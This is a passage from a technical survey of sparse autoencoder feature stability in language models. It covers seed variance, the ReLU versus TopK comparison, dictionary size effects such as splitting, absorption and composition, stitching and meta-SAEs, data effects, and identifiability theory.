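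A feature can have a good label and still not reappear in another run. Paulo and Belrose labelled every feature in two of their SAEs and found that features with matches in more runs had better label scores on average, but many features that appeared in only one run also scored well. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair, too, for its label scores. But a researcher with only the first SAE would have seen a specific, accurate label and had no way to tell from it that the feature was missing from the second.

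The same pattern holds for whole dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 as a control, the features could earn good label scores but rarely reappeared in other runs. Unstable features dominated over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though the architecture and SAE settings matched the main experiment. Identical SAE settings and text therefore can't by themselves explain the stability in the trained model, because they would have made the runs on the random network agree too.

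Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable features matter to the model by masking, which means setting chosen features to zero in the SAE's copy of the activations. They masked random sets of stable features and, separately, sets of unstable features four times as large, because unstable features fire less. They measured how well the copy still matched the original and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the copy. Masking the stable features did far more damage on both measures.

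On average, then, the features lost when the seed changes are not the ones the model relies on most. The test is weaker evidence about individual features, because random sets can easily miss a handful of influential ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by the damage caused by removing each one alone, and in five of its ten models the top 50 were much less likely than other features to have a match. Unstable features are also not just noise, since as a group they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run.

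### Can one run reveal which features are stable?

Training 96 SAEs to find out which features to trust takes a lot of compute, and most projects don't plan to train even three. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They counted a feature as stable if it had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in both other runs, and as unstable if it had no such match in either. They left out features with a match in only one.

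For each remaining feature, they computed six statistics from its own run, such as its firing frequency and average activation, and fitted a logistic regression classifier to them. At $k = 64$ the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Firing frequency alone reached 0.610, which fits the weak trend in the middle of Song and colleagues' table.

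The best single predictor of whether a feature would return was neighbour crowding (AUROC 0.816), the average cosine between the feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to learn an isolated direction but could divide a crowded region into different features.

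Crowding seems to predict which features really recur across seeds, although the reason is still unclear. In a dense region, a feature might pass the 0.7 threshold just by landing near a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues also compared activations. Stable features fired on the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. They also rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the best-matching features no better than chance.

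The classifier also works on models it wasn't fitted to. On Pythia-160M it scored 0.846, against 0.852 for a classifier fitted to that model's own features. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, against 0.823, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled each statistic using its average and spread in GPT-2. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. It transferred less well across training time, scoring 0.697 when fitted after 50 million tokens and applied after a billion. Someone with a finished TopK dictionary could use such a classifier to decide which features to label carefully, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about any one feature. Lim and colleagues haven't tested it on other SAE designs.

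### Why do the headline figures differ so much?

Song and colleagues report an average cosine (PW-MCC), while most others report the share of features that match above a threshold. A PW-MCC of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that 82% of the features survived. If every feature in one pair of dictionaries has a match at a cosine of 0.69, the average is 0.69 but the share above 0.7 is zero. If 60% of the features in another pair match perfectly and 40% match at 0.2, the average is almost the same, 0.68, but the share is 60%.

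The matching rule can matter even more. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares two rules on the same set of SAEs, both with a threshold of 0.7. About 1% of the features have a match in another run when they are compared by decoder cosine, and about 29% do when they are compared by the correlation of their activations.

The test for stability also gets stricter as the number of runs grows, so the 64% of features that Lim and colleagues found stable at $k = 64$ isn't directly comparable to the 52% that Gerasimov and colleagues found. A feature with a true reappearance rate of 0.8 has a 64% chance ($0.8^2$) of matching in both of two other runs, as the first study requires, but almost no chance of matching in 95% of 95 runs, as the second requires.

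Other differences lie in the SAEs themselves:

- **Dictionary size.** Larger dictionaries agree less. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run falls from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although $k$ also doubles at the last step.
- **Number of active features.** Paulo and Belrose found that raising $k$ reduces the overlap between runs. Lim and colleagues saw the stable share go from 64% at $k = 64$ to 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. The activations of Pythia-70M have only 512 dimensions, so at $k = 256$ the SAE uses half as many features as there are dimensions to describe each token, and the description is hardly sparse.
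- **Dead features.** Much of that last drop comes from features that never fire, which made up 69% of the dictionary at $k = 256$ and 1.4% at $k = 128$. Among features that do fire, about 16% were stable at $k = 256$. That is still far below the other two settings, so dead features explain only part of the fall.
- **Training.** Longer training brings runs closer together, but it doesn't remove the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% in Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs.

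Two comparisons show the combined effect of these differences. For TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan report that 67% of features have a match in another run, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 30% on Llama 3 8B. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries were an eighth of the size, and they required only a decoder cosine of 0.7, with no check on the encoder. On GPT-2 they found 46.5%, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues' average reappearance rate of 0.75 is equivalent to 75% for a typical pair of runs. These two groups used the same threshold, the same $k$ and neighbouring layers, and Delisle and Tan had the smaller dictionary, which should have raised their figure. The most likely causes are differences in training. Delisle and Tan used activations from 5 million tokens rather than a billion, and by default their seed changed the order of the training batches as well as the starting weights.

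Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order, which isolates the effect of the starting weights. This probably also makes the runs easier to match, as Lim and colleagues point out. A laboratory that retrains an SAE months later may well not reproduce the order, so for that laboratory their figures are better read as upper estimates of how many features survive.

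### Are ReLU or TopK SAEs steadier?

Published results differ on which SAE design keeps more of its features when the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2 and found that ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when both had about the same number of active features per token. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in every dictionary. In their results below, explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, with 1 being perfect.

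| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

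With just over 60 active features per token, the ReLU SAE has far more stable features than the TopK SAE but reconstructs activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but that trade-off doesn't explain the whole gap in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 reconstruct activations about equally well, yet 76% of the ReLU SAE's features are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. The ReLU SAE is less sparse at that point, since it uses almost three times as many features per token.

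Delisle and Tan provide the newest evidence favoring ReLU over TopK, from eight models and with similar sparsity for both designs. On GPT-2, 75.3% of ReLU features had a match, compared with 46.5% of TopK features. On Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 80.5% for ReLU and 66.8% for TopK.

Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK SAEs much more consistent across runs than ReLU SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the PW-MCC was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU. On Gemma-2-2B it was 0.79 and 0.57. They also argue that any two runs must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale, if the SAE copies its inputs perfectly with exactly $k$ features each, no two different choices of $k$ features give the same vector, and the data are varied enough. In a small artificial test with 16 true features, TopK recovered them with a score of 0.97 and ReLU with 0.63. But they set $k$ in that test to the true number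 of active features, which nobody knows for a language model, and their theoretical argument assumes perfect copying, which no SAE achieves on a language model's activations.

The two sides chose their settings differently. Delisle and Tan, like Paulo and Belrose, held sparsity roughly equal. Song and colleagues tried six settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that was $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried, and lower values of $k$ make TopK more consistent across seeds. For ReLU it was the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might have scored higher. The limited range of settings can't fully explain TopK's lead, because on Gemma-2-2B both of the best settings lay inside the range and TopK still scored much higher.

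Dead features are a more plausible explanation. PW-MCC averages over every feature, including those that never fire, and there is little reason to expect a dead feature's decoder direction to agree between runs. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU dictionaries had more dead features than their TopK ones, and the ReLU cosines had a peak at zero. If 60% of a dictionary's features were alive and matched at an average of 0.85, while the dead 40% matched at 0.1, its score would be $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, even though its live features would be more stable than the average TopK feature in Song and colleagues' experiment. Delisle and Tan count only live features, and Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the training loss that revives dead ones. Recomputing Song and colleagues' scores over live features alone would show how much of the disagreement remains.

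So far, the evidence favours ReLU at equal sparsity for features that fire, but it doesn't support a general ranking of designs. On GPT-2, for example, JumpReLU matches the explained variance of TopK's best copy (0.902) with a third as many unstable features. In Song and colleagues' tests, it ranked second to last on Pythia-160M (0.49) and second on Gemma-2-2B (0.74).

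## How do dictionary size and training data change the features?

Researchers usually retrain an SAE to get a larger dictionary or to use more or different training text, and rarely just to change the seed. A larger dictionary may split an old feature into narrower ones, merge several old features into one, or represent something the smaller dictionary missed. Training on more text makes features more reproducible, but this takes far longer than learning to reconstruct the activations well.

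### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting is the best known of these changes. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fired on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features covered the same text: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary characters.

A small calculation shows why training favours the split. Suppose the model's activation vector is (3, 1) on a base64 letter and (3, −1) on a base64 digit. A single feature with direction (1, 0) can fire at 3 on both, leaving a squared error of 1 on each. To remove that error, a second feature must fire on every token, and the ReLU penalty then applies to a total activation of 3 + 1 = 4. A larger dictionary has room for one feature that points along (3, 1) and another that points along (3, −1). Each copies the vector for its kind of token exactly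 with a single activation of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, so the penalty is lower.

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing on some of the tokens it should cover because a more specific feature also represents the general property on those tokens. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies this in features for the first letter of a word. Suppose the model represents "London" as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "begins with L" and one for the city. If each direction has its own feature, both fire at 1 and the penalty applies to a total of 2. If the London feature's decoder direction points along the sum instead, that feature can reconstruct the vector by itself, and the total falls to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The "begins with L" feature can then stay at zero on "London" and still fire on "lamp" and "ladder". The label "begins with L" would look correct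 in almost any sample of text, but a detector built on that feature would miss "London".

In composition, the general features can disappear altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one per colour and one per shape, and two of them would fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and only the "blue square" feature would fire. This uses one fewer active feature, the same saving as in the London example. The nine features carry no more information than the six, and none of them represents blue on its own.

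These effects depend on how strongly the SAE enforces sparsity. To detect splitting, *A is for Absorption* trains a classifier on only $k$ SAE features to recognise words beginning with a given letter, and checks whether accuracy jumps when $k$ rises by one. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, a second feature helped considerably for "L" but made little difference for "N". Sparser SAEs showed more splitting and more absorption, and absorption was also more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries. The SAE design seems to matter too. EleutherAI, a research group, cites a 2024 benchmark in which JumpReLU and TopK features split more often than ReLU features.

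*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows the size of the effect on Gemma-2-2B through absorption scores. For BatchTopK SAEs with 80 active features per token, average absorption rose from 9% with 16,384 features to 25% with 65,536. For ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features, it was 5% when about 1,290 features were active per token and 27% when 84 were. An SAE with about 1,290 active features per token is hardly sparse, so it is harder to read despite its lower absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, kept absorption at 2% or less with about 80 active features.

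### Moving features between dictionaries

Some features in a larger dictionary refine features from a smaller one, and others describe something new. To tell these apart, Leask and colleagues trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, using 300 million tokens of web text for each. The dictionary size doubled each time, from 768 features to 98,304. From the third dictionary upwards, the larger dictionaries described each token more accurately with about the same number of features. The squared reconstruction error fell from 1.89 to 1.14, while the number of active features per token stayed between 42 and 44.

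Their method, called stitching, uses the fact that an SAE's output is a sum. Anyone can take feature $j$ from the larger dictionary and add its contribution to the smaller dictionary's copy:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + z'_j\, d'_j$$

If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the feature supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already described that part of the activation, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

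Testing every combination of features would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them by decoder cosine. They call a feature of the larger dictionary "novel" if its highest cosine with any feature of the smaller one is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction" feature otherwise. In an earlier forum post on the same dictionaries, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask checked this rule by adding each of the second dictionary's 1,536 features to the first, one at a time.

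| Effect on the smaller dictionary's error | Novel features | Reconstruction features |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

The rule is much better at identifying new information than at identifying redundancy. About 96% of the novel features improved the copy, but so did 32% of the reconstruction features. Adding all 657 novel features at once cut the error by almost 10%.

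One novel feature in the larger dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller, 768-feature dictionary respond to words like "suggest" and "note" (cosine 0.35), "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and "protect" and "security" (0.30). On tokens where the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. So the smaller dictionary has no feature for the phrase and doesn't make up for it with a combination of others. By contrast, both dictionaries have a feature for the word "with", and the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

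Reconstruction features can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. They linked each feature in one dictionary to every feature in the other with which it had a cosine above 0.7. Features connected by links formed a group, and the group's members from the larger dictionary replaced those from the smaller one. Most swaps raised the error slightly, but nearly all reduced the number of active features. The researchers could move gradually from one dictionary to the next, from 768 features up to 12,288, by adding the novel features first and then swapping the groups.

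Between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.7, whereas 43% of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no match in the 768-feature one. Changing the size therefore changed the features far more than retraining alone. Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, and found that the error began to rise at a cosine of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. A feature of the larger Gemma dictionary whose best cosine is 0.5 would count as new under the usual threshold of 0.7, even though the smaller dictionary probably describes much of it already.

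Stitching might also be used to enlarge a dictionary without discarding it. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-feature dictionary and added features from each larger one in turn, but only those whose cosine similarity with every feature already collected was below 0.7. The result, Frankenstein's SAE, reconstructed activations better with 40,214 features than the ordinary dictionary did with 98,304. But it was much less sparse. A version with 10,485 features had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

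This method helps someone who wants to keep old labels because it leaves the old encoder rows unchanged, so the old features fire on the same tokens as before. Their decoder directions do change. The added features overlap with the old ones, so Bussmann and Leask had to retrain the decoder on 100 million tokens to stop the copy from counting the overlap twice. Two of the features they show ended up with cosine similarities of only 0.73 and 0.74 to their original directions, although they still promoted largely the same words. The old labels would probably still apply, but a stored edit would need a new test.

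### Breaking "Einstein" into parts

Some features of the larger dictionaries had high cosine similarity with several features of a smaller one, as we would expect if they were combinations of those features. To look for the components, Leask and colleagues built meta-SAEs, which are ordinary SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. A meta-SAE rewrites each feature as a sum of a few "meta-features".

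A sparse autoencoder trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary learned 2,304 meta-features, of which about four were active for each original feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

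Leask and colleagues tested whether these breakdowns make sense in general by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's active meta-features and asking it to pick the original feature out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled features that an SAE of similar size learns directly from GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with that of its nearest ordinary feature and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. Larger dictionaries therefore seem to contain many combinations of what smaller dictionaries represent separately.

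The breakdowns are incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The experiment also examined only the geometry of the dictionary, so GPT-2 might still use the Einstein direction as a single unit even though it is close to a sum of other directions.

### Mapping old features to a larger dictionary

Because of these changes, a simple table of old and new feature numbers can't record what happens when a dictionary grows. The examples above show what a search by decoder cosine would find in each case.

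| Change | Relation of old to new | What the cosine search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | one to many | Several good matches, such as 0.95 for both base64 features in the calculation |
| Composition | many to one | A weak match for each part: 0.71 if two equal parts combine, 0.58 if three do |
| Absorption | one to one, with exceptions | A near-perfect match for the general feature, with no sign of the missing tokens |
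| Novel feature | none to one | No old feature above the threshold |

Splitting is the easiest of these to handle because all the new features are close to the old one. Bussmann and Leask found that a weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary split into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-feature one, and the old direction was close to the average of the new ones. A researcher could restate an old finding about weekdays as a finding about the whole group of new features. But a finding about one day's feature need not hold for the others, and switching off only the Monday feature does much less than switching off the old weekday feature did.

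The search can fail completely when features combine. If three equally strong features at right angles combine into one, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so under the usual rule all three count as lost and the combined feature counts as new and unrelated. Few of the novel features in the 1,536-feature dictionary can be combinations like this. Adding one would count its parts twice and raise the error, but 628 of the 657 novel features lowered it. The risk is probably greater for the largest dictionaries, whose features the meta-SAE typically split into about four parts.

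Absorption changes what a feature means, but the feature still matches its earlier version by decoder direction. In the London example, the "begins with L" feature has the same decoder direction before and after absorption, so its decoder cosine is exactly 1. Only comparing the tokens on which the two versions fire would reveal the change, and only if the text mentioned London often enough.

On GPT-2, most features of a small dictionary have a close match in one four times the size, but only about a quarter of the larger dictionary's features have a close match in the smaller one. More old labels can therefore be carried over than the overall difference between the dictionaries would suggest, but most features in the larger dictionary would still need new labels.

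### More data, better agreement

An SAE trained on more text learns different features, even if the dictionary size stays the same. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used four SAE designs and three language models.

The SAE's copies of the model's activations became good very early in training. One measure, loss recovered, is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the copies as from the real activations, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features, 80 of them active per token, trained on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 after 500 million. Scores for the features' labels didn't improve steadily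 with more data.

The features themselves were much further from the 500-million-token reference. Ghosh and colleagues compared them using Paulo and Belrose's strict "shared" rule, which checks the encoder as well as the decoder. The table shows the percentage of features shared with the reference.

| Model | SAE design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
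| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

The figures rise in every row, but they don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to data. Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison between two separate 500-million-token dictionaries, which would give a realistic maximum. That maximum is probably well below 100%, since Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia-160M dictionaries shared only 42% of their features despite much longer training.

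It also matters whether the runs started from the same random weights, and they almost certainly did. The description of the training setup doesn't include a seed, but in two of three matched pairs of ReLU features on Gemma, the feature has the same number in the 5-million-token dictionary and in the reference (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With unrelated starting weights, that would happen in about one in 16,384 pairs at the study's smaller dictionary size and one in 65,536 at the larger.

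Because the dictionaries share a starting point, their differences can't come from the seed, but some of their agreement is hard to interpret. In the 5-million-token BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings paired 67% of features with the same partner, even though only 2.2% passed the cosine thresholds. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts appear early. But two features that began with identical weights may stay slightly more similar to each other than to any other feature, whatever they later come to represent.

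Feature 2782 looks like such a case. Its label in the smaller run is about the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its label in the reference is about mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Its encoder and decoder cosines average below 0.2. Feature 1507, by contrast, has a cosine above 0.8 and fires on comparative adjectives and adverbs in both dictionaries. A feature that never fires could also inflate the ReLU percentages, because it might keep its starting direction in both runs and count as a perfect match.

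The amount of training is uncertain too. Ghosh and colleagues state that every run had the same number of optimisation steps and that each selected activation was used once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations provide about 2,400 steps and 500 million provide about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true of every run. If the runs with fewer activations were shorter, part of the rise in shared features comes from longer training rather than more varied text.

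### What would guarantee agreement?

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a reduced-data run and a full run must converge on the same features. Let $\bar D_1$ be a table of the full run's decoder directions, each scaled to length 1, and let $\bar D_q$ be the same for a run that uses a random fraction $q$ of the activations. The distance between them is

$$d_D = \min_P \|\bar D_q - \bar D_1 P\|_F$$

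where $P$ puts the features in a different order and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. The theorem says that for any fixed $q$ above zero, this distance shrinks towards zero with probability approaching one as the amount of data grows, and so does the same distance for the encoder. It requires four conditions:

- Both runs have the same design and aim to minimise the same average loss over the same population of activations.
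- As the samples grow, the loss measured on each sample approaches that average for every possible setting of the weights.
- Training comes ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All the settings with the lowest average loss contain the same features, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of features has a clearly higher loss.

The first three conditions ensure that both runs approach the lowest average loss. The fourth is that only one set of features achieves this loss, so both runs must approach the same set.

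The theorem doesn't specify how many tokens are enough, because it requires both samples to grow without limit, and its fourth condition assumes that there is a single best dictionary. But the reasoning in the proof also applies to two runs that differ only in their seed, so if such runs keep disagreeing however much data they get, at least one condition must fail.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the longest test of this, repeating their main GPT-2 experiment with training lengths from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell quickly at first and then levelled off, from about 10% at a billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The share of stable features was still rising slowly at that point. Some features remain unstable either because training fails to reach the lowest loss or because several dictionaries achieve nearly the same loss.

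Longer training makes most features more consistent between seeds, even without new data. In Liu's modular-arithmetic experiment, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass over the same data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

However, agreement early in training can be misleading. When Liu restarted features that had stopped firing, a common repair, the mean maximum cosine between seeds jumped to 0.888 at the 10th pass, but then fell below that of SAEs trained without the repair.

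Training length may explain part of the apparent effect of dictionary size. On Pythia-410M, Liu compared dictionaries with 1.3 to 10 features per effective dimension of the activations. With enough training, dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every size, so an apparent limit on dictionary size disappeared.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results for different dictionary sizes are less consistent. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Larger dictionaries may need more training before anyone can fairly judge their stability, though Liu's experiments didn't include the Pythia layer.

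### Changing the text

Both the choice and the amount of training text can change the features. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no method that only tries to reconstruct those activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. For example, if every square in the corpus is blue, an SAE has no evidence that colour and shape are separate. Adding some red squares would provide that evidence, and a retrained SAE might then replace its "blue square" feature with one for "blue" and one for "square", even though the language model hadn't changed.

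Small-scale tests on layer 8 of GPT-2 suggest that changing the training corpus replaces more features than changing the seed. With TopK dictionaries of 12,288 features, just over half the features had a close match when only the seed changed. When only the corpus changed, fewer than a third had a close match between two broad collections of text, and 6% to 15% did when one corpus consisted of simple children's stories. These are single comparisons, so the exact shares could easily shift, but the gap is large. The SAEs still reconstructed activations from one another's corpora fairly well, so checking only the reconstruction error on new text would miss most of the change in features.

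The choice of activations from the same text also affects the features. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation vector furthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, farthest-point sampling selected vectors that were 29% longer on average, so the SAE trained on an unusual part of the activation space. Across all their models and designs, it produced better label scores in 79% of comparisons but reconstructed activations less accurately. A laboratory that changes how it filters activations between versions may therefore change its features even if the corpus stays the same.

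Another option is to train the SAE on text generated by the language model itself. Cho and colleagues propose this in *FaithfulSAE* (2025) because an outside corpus may contain text unlike anything the model was trained on. According to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs trained on model-generated text agreed better across seeds. That would help when a laboratory retrains an SAE on an unchanged model. But an updated model would generate different text, so the laboratory would have to keep the old text to compare the two versions on the same corpus.

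## Why do features shift, and is there a fixed set to find?

Some features differ between runs even after very long training. The model may have a single correct set of features that training often fails to find, or several sets may describe the activations equally well, with the starting weights determining which one a run produces. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations, and they disagree about whether a correct set exists.

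### When two runs have to agree

Suppose that three features always fire together at similar strengths and point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On one token they fire at 4, 5 and 3, which gives the vector (4, 5, 3). A second SAE could instead learn the directions

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

and write the same vector as $5b_1 + 4b_2 + 3b_3$. Both copies are exact, both use three features, and in both the activations add up to 12, so neither the TopK rule nor the ReLU penalty favours one over the other. Yet no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, all three features have disappeared.

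The two sets no longer fit equally well if the first feature sometimes fires alone. The first set can represent the vector (4, 0, 0) with one feature, but the second would need an activation of −1.33 on $b_2$, and activations can't be negative. With enough variety of this kind in the data, only one set of directions fits.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015) that states when this happens. Let $A$ be the table of decoder directions and $f$ a list of activations with at most $k$ non-zero entries, so that the SAE describes a vector as $x = Af$. The dictionary meets the spark condition if, for any two such lists,

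$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

This condition means that no vector has two different descriptions that use $k$ or fewer features. Because $f - f'$ can have up to $2k$ non-zero entries, the condition requires any $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A space cannot have more independent directions than dimensions, so $k$ can be at most half the dimension. Lim and colleagues found very few stable features in the Pythia-70M dictionaries with $k = 256$ and 512 dimensions, which are exactly at that limit.

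Now suppose that a second dictionary $A'$ also meets the spark condition and describes the same data exactly with at most $k$ features per vector. If the data contain a suitable set of examples, then

$$A' = A P D$$

where $P$ puts the columns in a different order and $D$ rescales them. The two runs have learned the same features.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples exists for a dictionary of $n$ features. Song and colleagues' artificial test used 16 features and $k = 3$, for which the formula gives 940,800 examples. Their TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000, so fewer can be enough. For 16,384 features and $k = 20$, their best setting on Pythia-160M, the formula gives about $10^{133}$. No corpus is nearly that large, so the theorem can't show that a real training set is varied enough.

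Song and colleagues argue that TopK training also encourages the spark condition. They reason that if the encoder $E$ always recovers the list of activations $f$ from the vector $Af$ that the list produces, so that $E(Af) = f$, then two different lists can't produce the same vector. But perfect recovery on the data ensures this only for combinations of features that occur there, while the spark condition covers every combination.

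### What goes wrong in practice

The theorem compares two perfect solutions, but training may not reach even one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though a better setting exists elsewhere. The starting weights determine which optimum a run reaches. They found the low overlap surprising, since different local optima could have shared most of their features.

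Even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations, because the encoder can vary separately. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders make different features fire on the same inputs. An SAE's encoder is also very simple. It multiplies the input by its weights once and keeps the largest results. On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of an SAE that allows negative activations. The sets of features that fired on an input overlapped by 49% when the SAEs' own encoders selected them, and by 91% when a standard search algorithm selected them from the same dictionaries.

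In Song and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between runs also depended on the number of learned features. Agreement was highest when this number equaled the number of features in the data (the matched regime), and lower when there were too many learned features (the redundant regime) or too few (the compressive regime).

A single dictionary can be in all three regimes at once, because some concepts are much more common than others. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 features on data with 800 true features, in ten equal groups whose frequencies fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The number of learned features that went to group $i$, with frequency $p_i$, roughly followed

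$$D_i = n\,\frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4$$

The table shows the formula's results for their dictionary and, by extrapolation, for one five times as large. Each group contains 80 true features.

| Group | Relative frequency | Learned features, dictionary of 80 | Learned features, dictionary of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 1 | 38 | 188 |
| Second | 1/2 | 14 | 71 |
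| Tenth | 1/10 | 1 or 2 | 7 or 8 |

The most common group occurs ten times as often as the rarest but receives about 25 times as many features. In the larger dictionary, it has more than twice as many features as it needs, the second group has about the right number, and the tenth has far too few. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore make its common features less consistent while there is still too little room for the rare ones. This also helps explain why rare features tend to match less well between runs.

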